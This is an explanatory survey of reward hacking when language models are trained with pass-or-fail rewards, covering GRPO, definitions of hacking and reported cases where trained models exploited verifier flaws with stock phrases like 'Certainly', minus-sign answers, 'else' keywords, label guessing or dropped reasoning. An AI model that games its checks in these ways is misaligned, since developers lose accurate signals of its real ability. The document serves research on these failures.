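# Reward hacking on superficial patterns when language models are trained with sparse pass-or-fail rewards

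## Training a language model on pass-or-fail rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In one common form, the model writes an answer to a question, a checker marks the whole answer pass or fail, and the model receives no other feedback. The mark is easy to produce and, for a question with a known answer, usually right, but it does not show how the model reached the answer. Training may therefore strengthen a surface feature that the checker accepts, such as a stock phrase, a layout or a guessed label, without improving the skill the developer wanted. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. How readily pass-or-fail marks lead to reward hacking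 is an open question, and the answer depends largely on details of the training procedure.

### Policy, rollout and verifier

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, which is called a policy and written π. A rollout is one complete answer that the trainer samples from the policy.

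*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes language model training in terms that reinforcement learning first developed for problems like games and robot control. The "state" is the prompt plus the text so far, and the "action" is the next token. Each new state is the old one with a token added, so the only randomness comes from the policy, which is the model choosing tokens. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last.

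The verifier is the program or model that assigns the pass-or-fail reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For mathematics, it usually compares the final answer with a known one, and for programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) also counts checks on constraints, such as a required format, as verification.

These checks can be very simple. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models on competition mathematics with a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. Other developers combine several checks. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning about images, an answer earns its accuracy point if either a fixed rule or a second language model accepts it, and a separate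 format check makes up a fifth of the total reward. Accepting either verdict gives credit to correct answers that a rigid rule would reject, but also to any wrong answer that one of the two checks mistakenly accepts.

### From marks to updates

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward J, the average mark over the training prompts and the policy's rollouts for them. Because each mark is 0 or 1, J is the verifier's pass rate. The intended task affects J only through the verifier.

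To raise J, the trainer needs to know which small changes to the model's parameters would help. A string comparison or a test suite offers no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets round this by taking the slope of the policy's own probabilities:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters increases a quantity fastest. E is an average over prompts x and over rollouts y from the current policy. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout y, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes that rollout more likely. The advantage A(x, y) is a number that scales this change, making the rollout more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

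The formula relies on the fact that the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through the calculus in full. This identity lets a trainer write the gradient of the average reward as the average of each output's reward times the gradient of its log-probability, and estimate that average by sampling. The verifier only has to return a number and doesn't need to be differentiable.

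In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward itself, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A pass makes its rollout more likely, and a fail has no effect because its gradient is multiplied by zero. Trainers usually subtract a baseline first, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, so that a pass counts as better than expected and a fail as worse. A baseline that does not depend on the particular rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged (the policy's probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero) and makes each gradient estimate less noisy. Lambert points out that the noise matters more than usual here because sparse rewards are zeros and ones and do not cluster around a middle value.

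The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum of one term per token. So in this basic form, the same advantage multiplies every token's term, whether or not that token affected whether the answer passed.

### Where the reward comes from

An outcome reward scores the finished answer, while a process reward scores each step of the working, so training can separate sound steps from faulty ones. In the version Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all the steps that end at or after it, so a token isn't penalised for a faulty step that came before it. The obstacle is labelling the steps. Human annotation of every step is expensive. The automatic substitute is to finish the answer many times from a given step and see how the attempts turn out, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that this often produces worse labels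 than people do. An outcome reward may need only one comparison of two strings.

Rewards also differ in who or what judges the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model is trained to increase that score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR.

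Developers chose rule-based checks partly because they thought them hard to game. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the Chinese company DeepSeek's model on reasoning tasks without neural reward models, because they had found such reward models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes computing power. Trained with only rules for accuracy and format, an early version improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and many developers adopted the method.

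Reward hacking can still occur with verifiable rewards. Mroueh repeats the view that they are "thought to be less prone to reward hacking", but adds that the *Tulu 3* team saw hacking on verifiable constraints when only a weak penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Guo and colleagues list reward hacking among the limits of their method because it depends on a reliable verifier, which some tasks, such as writing, do not have.

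### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets its baseline by having the policy answer the same question many times. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, scoring rollouts with a learned reward model. They argued that comparing answers within a group suits such models because they are trained on comparisons. They did not design GRPO around pass-or-fail rewards, but using the two together later became standard.

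For each prompt the trainer samples a group of G rollouts. G was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The verifier or reward model scores them, giving r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token of rollout i then receives Aᵢ, from the opening word to the last digit of the answer.

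Take a group of eight in which one rollout passes. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each of the seven others gets about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group. Mroueh gives the general rule for 0/1 marks: if a share p of the group passes, each pass receives √((1−p)/p) and each fail receives −√(p/(1−p)). For groups of eight this comes to:

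| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare pass therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare fail gets a large negative one. When all eight scores are the same, each equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no reward signal. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero in this case. A verifier that gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail produces the same table as one that gives 1 and 0, because the subtraction and the division remove any shift or change of scale.

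After this normalisation, the advantage takes at most two values within a group and is constant along each answer. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* describes the normalisation as turning a sparse binary signal into a dense, continuous one, which is generous. The calculation also uses only the marks, so the one pass in eight gets 2.65 whether it was a correct derivation, a lucky guess or a phrase that fooled the verifier.

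The trainer then changes the policy so as to increase the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ] − β · KL }

The sums run over the rollouts i in the group and the tokens t in each rollout, and |yᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t in rollout i under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout.

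Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Once a token in a passing rollout becomes more than 1+ε times as likely as when it was sampled, or a token in a failing rollout less than 1−ε times as likely, its advantage stops contributing to the gradient. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 is clipped once it rises above 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without being clipped. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping matters only when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts. Shao and colleagues took one step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used ε = 10, a very loose limit.

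The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning began. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets its strength. That strength has fallen over time, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* and zero in many later systems. Liu and colleagues argue that RLHF needs the penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, but that a rule-based verifier isn't limited to such text, so the penalty can be dropped. This is sound as long as the rule grades correctly whatever text the policy comes to produce. If it doesn't, dropping the penalty removes one of the few constraints that would have limited the policy's drift.

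### Close relatives

According to Yang and colleagues, methods of this type, which use no second network to estimate value, dominate current practice. Studies of reward hacking also often use four other algorithms, which differ from GRPO mainly in their baseline and scaling.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, trains a value model to predict the remaining reward at each token and uses that prediction as the baseline. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied to language models in *Back to Basics* (2024), subtracts the mean score of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which still subtracts the group mean but drops the divisions by standard deviation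 and answer length. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and several universities, raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28, discards groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, weights all tokens in a group equally, penalises overlong answers and omits the KL penalty.

In the one-in-eight group, Dr. GRPO gives the passing rollout 0.875 and each of the others −0.125, while RLOO gives 1 and about −0.14. These values differ only by a constant factor of 8/7, which a change in learning rate would cancel out. Dropping the length division has more effect. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length reinforces each token more in short passing answers than in long ones, and penalizes each token less in long failing answers. In their runs, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO.

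## What counts as hacking a reward through surface features

GRPO and related algorithms train a model to pass the verifier more often. Whether the model also gets better at the intended task depends on what mistakes the verifier makes and whether the model can learn to cause them. Researchers therefore compare the verifier's reward with the true reward, which is what a perfect checker of the intended task would give. The verifier produces a false positive when it passes an answer that fails the intended task, and a false negative when it fails an answer that achieves it.

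### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the definition that much later work builds on. Write J_V for a policy's average verifier reward and J_T for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_V(π′) > J_V(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the reward from the verifier but lowers performance on the task. Suppose π solves 60 problems out of 100 and passes on exactly those, while π′ solves only 30 but opens every answer with a phrase that always makes the verifier accept the answer. Replacing π with π′ raises the pass rate from 60% to 100%.

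An incomplete reward is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more than another that cleans more rooms. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant.

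Because a language model samples its answers at random, a single wrong answer that the verifier accepts is enough to make the verifier hackable. For example, a policy that gives a correct answer half the time and an obviously wrong answer the other half has a verifier reward and a true reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the wrongly accepted answer 60% of the time, and the obviously wrong answer otherwise, has a verifier reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0. Almost every practical verifier is hackable in this sense, even if the model would never produce the answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition becomes informative when the two policies being compared, π and π′, are ones that training produces.

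Whether a model counts as hacking still depends on what it is compared with. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in a verifier and used it to train models. One model scored higher after training on both the faulty verifier's reward and the true reward, which is accuracy. But compared with the same model trained with a correct verifier, it scored higher on the faulty verifier's reward and lower on the true reward, which counts as hacking.

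Both inequalities are strict, so the definition excludes exploits that do no damage. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Wahi treats this as exploiting the evaluator, which seems right even though the true reward did not fall.

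The definition applies to policies, not single answers. For single answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use a practical test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*: an answer is a hack if it passes while the loophole exists and fails once they close it.

### Errors that a policy can learn

A surface pattern is a feature of an answer that a model can produce without doing the task, such as an opening phrase or a certain length. The pattern is a trigger if it causes the verifier to pass wrong answers. Some verifier errors have no trigger, so Egashira and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones.

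An error is random if, once the correctness of an answer is fixed, nothing else about the question or the answer affects the chance of a wrong mark. Let a be the share of wrong answers that pass and b the share of correct answers that fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, write the average mark as

average mark = a + (1 − a − b) · R

where R is the true reward, 1 or 0. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a, and what remains is the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, correct answers pass 90% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time, so the signal has 70% of its proper strength. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds a further factor.)

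Suppose one of two wrong answers begins with "Certainly". If errors in the reward are random, both answers have a 20% chance of passing. Training may reinforce the word by chance in one batch and discourage it in the next, but on average the word does not increase the reward, so there is no habit for the policy to learn.

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or the answer. Suppose a verifier passes every answer that begins with "Certainly" and fails all other wrong answers. Training can then reinforce the use of that word. The false-positive rate also depends on the model's answers, not just on the verifier. If 2% of wrong answers begin with "Certainly", the false-positive rate is 2%. If training raises that share to 90%, the false-positive rate rises to 90% too, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

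Even some systematic errors give the policy nothing to learn. A wrong entry in an answer key affects only one question, and the policy doesn't choose its questions. Programming tests that miss certain bugs can behave similarly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false positives from a deployed test suite rather than errors that experimenters planted. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

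Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. Training reinforces only sampled rollouts, so a trigger is harmless for a weak model that never writes it, but a stronger model may learn to exploit it.

### Kinds of surface pattern

Stock phrases and keywords work mostly against checkers that are language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also report that lone symbols and generic openings to a line of reasoning raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A checker that is an ordinary program can have the same weakness. Wang, Joshi and colleagues deliberately built one checker that accepted any code containing the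 keyword "else" and another that accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. Some models trained against the mathematics checker left their reasoning unchanged and put a minus sign in front of the result.

Layout and format affect any checker that has to find the answer before judging it. The usual error is to reject a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based mathematics checkers pass an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers, often missing the rest because of notation. Models learn to avoid those rejections, for example by appending the box that a checker looks for. Layout becomes a trigger only when the checker gives credit for it regardless of the content, as a learned judge may do for confident-looking formatting.

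Reward models trained on human preferences tend to score long answers higher, so policies learn to pad, while a bonus for brevity leads them to shorten their answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for correctness to a reward for staying under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone gave a correct 205-token solution, while one trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. A checker that only compares final answers gives no bonus for length or brevity, so neither can trigger its reward.

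A model can exploit questions with few possible answers by guessing or giving a default label. On multiple-choice logic problems, for example, it can always pick the option that is most often correct in the training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) call this a "finite-answer-space" loophole in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. A related shortcut appears in tasks that ask for a general rule but check only the labels the rule predicts. One model that Gupta and Joshi discuss listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of hard tasks. Guessing differs from the other patterns because the verifier may be right to mark the label correct.

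Tampering changes the verifier or its surroundings, for example by overwriting a test file, whereas a surface pattern is part of the answer and leaves the verifier unchanged. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between a flawed reward and a poorly constrained environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy. The distinction is useful mainly because fixing a flawed reward requires a new scoring rule, while protecting a test file requires restricting the model's access to it.

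A memorised answer is correct, but only for its own question. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The verifier correctly accepts memorised answers, but it is a mistake to read the score as evidence of ability on new problems.

Learning a required format is part of the task, so it isn't reward hacking. When the prompt requires the final answer in a box and the model starts to use one, verifier reward and true reward rise together. It would still be wrong to report this gain as better reasoning, since it may reflect little improvement in arithmetic.

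### Four hard cases

Whether a response counts as reward hacking sometimes depends on whether the intended task is only to give a correct answer or also to reason soundly. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that if the reasoning counts, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

| Case | If only the answer counts | If the reasoning counts too |
| --- | --- | --- |
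| Correct answer that also carries the trigger | Not a hack | Not a hack, if the reasoning is sound |
| Lucky guess | Not a hack | A hack |
| Reasoning dropped, accuracy unchanged | Not a hack | A hack if dropping it also gained verifier reward |
| Language changed to get correct answers past a faulty checker | Not a hack | Not a hack, if the reasoning is sound |

When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "Certainly", a model learned to put it in front of mostly correct working. A correct answer that begins with "Certainly" would still pass if the loophole were closed, so it is not a hack by the test for single answers. The policy that produced it may still be a hack, because if the word guarantees a pass, careless answers get the same reward as careful ones and training no longer pushes the model to improve.

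Whether a lucky guess counts as hacking depends on how the task is defined. Suppose one policy always chooses the most common label and is right on 30% of questions, while another reasons soundly to the answer on 25% and fails on the rest. If only answers count, the guesser earns more of both the true reward and the verifier reward. If reasoning also counts, the guesser's true reward is 0 but its verifier reward is still higher than the other policy's, which meets the definition of hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues take this stricter view and use a language model to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer. A middle position counts only answers but includes questions from outside the training set. A guesser that has learned the most common training label then loses true reward if that label is less common in those questions.

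If the developer wanted only answers, a model that drops its working and stays equally accurate has lost nothing. If the developer also wanted checkable reasoning, the true reward has fallen, but a verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward as before, so the strict definition of reward hacking still isn't met. It is met once something, such as a brevity bonus, rewards the omission. Shorter working isn't in itself a sign of hacking. When Li and colleagues gave the bonus only to correct answers, a model solved the same remainder problem briefly and correctly. Yet the smallest model that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained against the "else" loophole also stopped reasoning altogether. Missing reasoning therefore can't show whether a model is hacking the reward without a separate measure of accuracy.

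In the language case, Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. The model adapted to a fault in the checker, but the fault was a false negative, and avoiding it raised both rewards. This is true whether or not the reasoning counts. The case could count as hacking if the task required answers in the user's language, because every Chinese answer to an English question would then be a failure.

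Researchers often decide what counts as reward hacking separately for each experiment. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses narrow definitions for each environment because of "reasonable ambiguity" about which strategies qualify. Such definitions make the labels reproducible, but hacking rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. For example, a rate based on closing a loophole in the verifier will miss lucky guesses that a judge of the model's reasoning would count as hacking.

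### Hacking as exploitation of a compressed objective

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the proxy compression hypothesis as a general explanation of reward hacking. People want many things from an answer, such as truthfulness, appropriate tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a score, and so gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both pass. Optimisation then amplifies whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce, and that behaviour can become entrenched as the policy and evaluator repeatedly adapt to each other.

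The hypothesis fits the patterns above reasonably well. It explains why a pass mark can't distinguish a derivation from a guess, and why padding under a learned reward model and guessing under an exact checker look like versions of one problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues class phrases, formatting and length as surface features and place fabricated reasoning one level deeper, followed by manipulating a judge and then tampering with the environment.

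Compression alone does not produce a preference for the worse answer, though. GRPO gives every passing answer in a group the same advantage, so guesses displace derivations only if they pass more often or start out more common. The hypothesis explains the preference by assuming that shortcuts are easier, which is plausible for a stock phrase. But the survey organises other people's results and does not measure how much easier shortcuts are, so its description of hacking as an "inevitable consequence" of compression is stronger than its evidence. Much of RLVR also lacks one of the three forces, because the policy changes but the fixed rule that grades it does not adapt.

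Wahi raises two further objections. First, a single score can still rank answers correctly. For example, adding a constant to every true reward makes every score wrong without changing which answer is best. Second, a policy can find an evaluator's errors without moving far from its starting point. Wahi imagines three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the evaluator scores at 1. If the policy moves far, putting 70% of its probability on one of the other outputs, its average score falls to 0.15. If it moves only slightly, giving the overrated output a 40% chance, its average score rises to 0.40.

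A direct test would hold the model and the task fixed and vary how much information the verifier discards. Egashira and colleagues came close to this by comparing a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, so the amount of information a verifier discards does not by itself predict how much it harms the trained model.

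## How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach a short answer

A pass-or-fail mark gives little information about any one answer. Researchers use "sparse reward" for two different problems, and confusing them can lead people to expect this lack of information to be worst when the answer is short and contains little reasoning.

### Late rewards and rare passes

A reward can be sparse because it comes late, which makes it hard to tell which part of the answer earned it. It can also be sparse because passes are rare, so nearly every answer scores 0 and the trainer has few successes to compare with the failures.

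Late rewards and rare passes can occur separately. A competent model that solves school arithmetic in 300 tokens passes most of the time but still gets only one mark, at the end. A model that has to name a six-digit number in one go answers in a few tokens, so its reward comes with little delay, but it almost never passes. A yes/no question has neither problem, because the answer is a token or two long and blind guessing passes half the time. Shortening an answer makes the reward come sooner but has no fixed effect on how often the model passes, which depends on the number of possible answers and on how good the model is.

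### At most one bit per answer

A bit is the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. A mark with two possible values can't carry more than one bit, and it carries less when the outcome is predictable. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, the average information in one mark is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information per answer when the pass rate is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. This limit doesn't depend on the answer's length, so at a 50% pass rate a five-token answer provides at most 0.2 bits per token, and a 5,000-token answer at most 0.0002.

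People usually ask how a pass-or-fail reward can teach a model to produce long answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, in which every token contributes to the loss, with reinforcement learning, in which a rollout that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens receives a single number at the end. By that comparison, long chains of reasoning get less feedback per token than short answers.

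Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested one consequence of the bound. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. If reinforcement learning absorbs very little information, a tiny add-on should be enough. The company estimated that a run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, could provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for Llama-3.1-8B, at rank 1, has about three million parameters. In the company's mathematics runs, rank 1 did as well as training every weight. This fits the one-bit argument but doesn't prove it, because a small add-on might also be enough if the useful change to the weights is simple, however much information it took to find.

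A few bits of reward can improve a model's accuracy a lot when they only have to select among things the model can already do. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four problems, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 33% to 63%. Four problems could hardly have taught the model algebra. Liu and colleagues had found that the same model, with no further training, scored 33.0% with the Qwen prompt template and 61.8% with no template. The similarity between the two results suggests that much of the gain came from restoring a way of answering that the template had suppressed. Pass-or-fail rewards can select sound reasoning in this way, but they can also select a habit that happens to get past the verifier.

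### One advantage for every token

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's equal credit for every token follows whenever the only reward comes at the end and the trainer does not discount it for earlier tokens. The reward still to come is then the same final reward at every position in the answer, and the baseline is a single number for the whole group.

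The theorem leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it defines the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. Leaving out the division doesn't affect the uniformity, but it does affect the paper's second conclusion, that advantages become small when nearly all rollouts fail. With the division, the only passing rollout in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65.

Because the advantage is constant along an answer, each rollout contributes one direction in the space of the model's weights, multiplied by one number. Call that direction ψ. It is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole answer. With pass-or-fail marks, and leaving out length division, the group's update is proportional to

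(average ψ of the passes) − (average ψ of the fails)

The trainer thus learns only from how the passing answers differ, on average, from the failing ones.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how varied these contributions are. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-4B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. Every 50 steps they stacked the rollouts' contributions to selected layers into a matrix and computed its effective rank, (Σσ)² / Σσ², where the σ are the matrix's singular values. The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that account for the matrix. It stayed near 2 for every group size, so even eight rollouts pushed the weights in only about two independent directions. They call this rank collapse.

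The cause of the low rank is less certain than its measurement. In their abstract, Mishra and colleagues attribute it to advantages summing to zero, but by their own count that constraint still allows a rank of seven in a group of eight. They hypothesize that the rest of the collapse occurs because answers to the same prompt share much of their wording and so push the model in similar directions. A group of two could not have had a rank above two in any case. Larger groups learned faster despite the low rank, so the extra rollouts did help. Mishra and colleagues also suggest that uniform credit makes a model learn whole templates instead of the steps inside them. That would matter a good deal for reward hacking, but they did not test it.

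Credit also varies more across a group than within one answer. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, so each pass gets +1 and each fail gets −1. Four rollouts open with "Let x be", and three of those pass. The other four open with "The answer is", and one passes. Each token in "Let x be" receives +1 three times and −1 once, for a total of +2, while each token in "The answer is" receives a total of −2. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general result that GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared opening by the average mark of the rollouts that contain it. Their proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token in the group.

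When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on mathematics with groups of six rollouts, 99.8% of the groups contained a shared opening, though two rollouts needed only the same first token to count. The share of tokens inside shared openings grew as the model's accuracy levelled off. Credit based on shared openings still can't identify a decisive step in the middle of an answer once the rollouts have diverged.

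A pass-or-fail reward can also penalise a good beginning. Sullivan and Koller had a small model, GPT-2, write strings of four letters, each L or R. In one setting, one string earned 1, the others with the same first letter earned −1, and all remaining strings earned 0.7. The model produced the best string early in training, but by the last 50 steps it had stopped doing so in all five runs. Their rewards were not pass-or-fail, but the same thing can happen with ones that are. If a weak model usually makes a mistake after a sound first step, that first step loses probability. The strings were only four tokens long, so keeping answers short does not by itself solve the problem of assigning credit.

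### Groups in which every answer gets the same mark

If each of the eight answers in a group passes independently with probability p, the chance that they all get the same mark, and so give no reward signal, is (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸.

| Pass rate | Average information in one mark (bits) | Groups of eight with no reward signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
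| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 66% |

At a 5% pass rate, about 66% of groups of eight answers fail entirely and provide no training signal. In another 28%, exactly one answer passes. So five out of six of the groups that do provide a signal have only one passing answer, and if that answer was a lucky guess, the guess gets all of the positive credit. Larger groups are less likely to fail entirely. With 64 rollouts, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, fewer than 4% of groups would.

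In practice, more groups can give no signal than this arithmetic implies. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on 200 programming exercises from the MBPP benchmark, using groups of four rollouts. 83% of rollouts earned zero, and 74% of groups gave no signal. If the passes had been spread evenly, all four rewards would have matched in only about 47% of groups, so the passes must have clustered on certain exercises or in certain stages of training. The model earned almost nothing in around the first 600 steps.

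Harder datasets pose the same problem for larger models. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 52% of roughly 900,000 competition problems, and infers that over half of such a dataset would probably yield no gradient. That may be too pessimistic, because a model that fails a problem once can still pass it in one of eight attempts. *GHPO* also notes that the number of informative prompts changes from batch to batch, which makes the updates noisier.

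Training also loses signal when the model succeeds. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, using groups of eight rollouts, after removing problems that a reference model never solved. The share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as more groups became entirely correct. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems peaked at 46.3%, then fell to 43.0%. The model could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, so short answers do not explain these results.

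### Do short answers get less credit signal?

A shorter answer has fewer tokens that could receive credit for the reward, and in a one-token answer all the credit goes to that token. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. A small network was given images of handwritten digits, chose one digit for each image, and received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if not. It was never given the correct labels. Training with a single-sample version of GRPO reduced its error rate to 5.9%. A pass-or-fail reward on a one-token answer was therefore enough to teach a real skill, although to a small image classifier and not to a language model.

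Kaddour also varied the length of the answer directly. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, had to reverse a sequence in which each token had two possible values. It received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Training ran for 2,000 steps, each using 100 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. The errors below are the percentages of sequences with any mistake. The starting pass rate is that of random guessing, (1/2) to the power of the length.

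| Length in tokens | Starting pass rate | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty | Target policy optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.78% | 14.5% | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 27.6% | 92.5% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 0.20% | 30.0% | over 95% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 50.4% | over 95% | 7.4% |

GRPO did worse as answers got longer, the opposite of what the claim about short answers predicts. But the test does not isolate length, because each extra token also halves the starting pass rate. About six of the 100 groups in the first batch would contain a pass at seven tokens, and fewer than one would at ten. A cleaner test would lengthen the answers while holding the pass rate fixed.

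Target policy optimisation, Kaddour's own method, uses the pass-or-fail rewards to compute how probability should be divided among a group's answers, then trains the policy to match that division. It received the same kind of rewards as GRPO, from groups of the same size, and in one set of runs its error hardly changed with answer length. In a second set, its error rose to 19.0% at ten tokens, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. So the rewards contained enough information to learn the task, and much of GRPO's difficulty came from how it used them.

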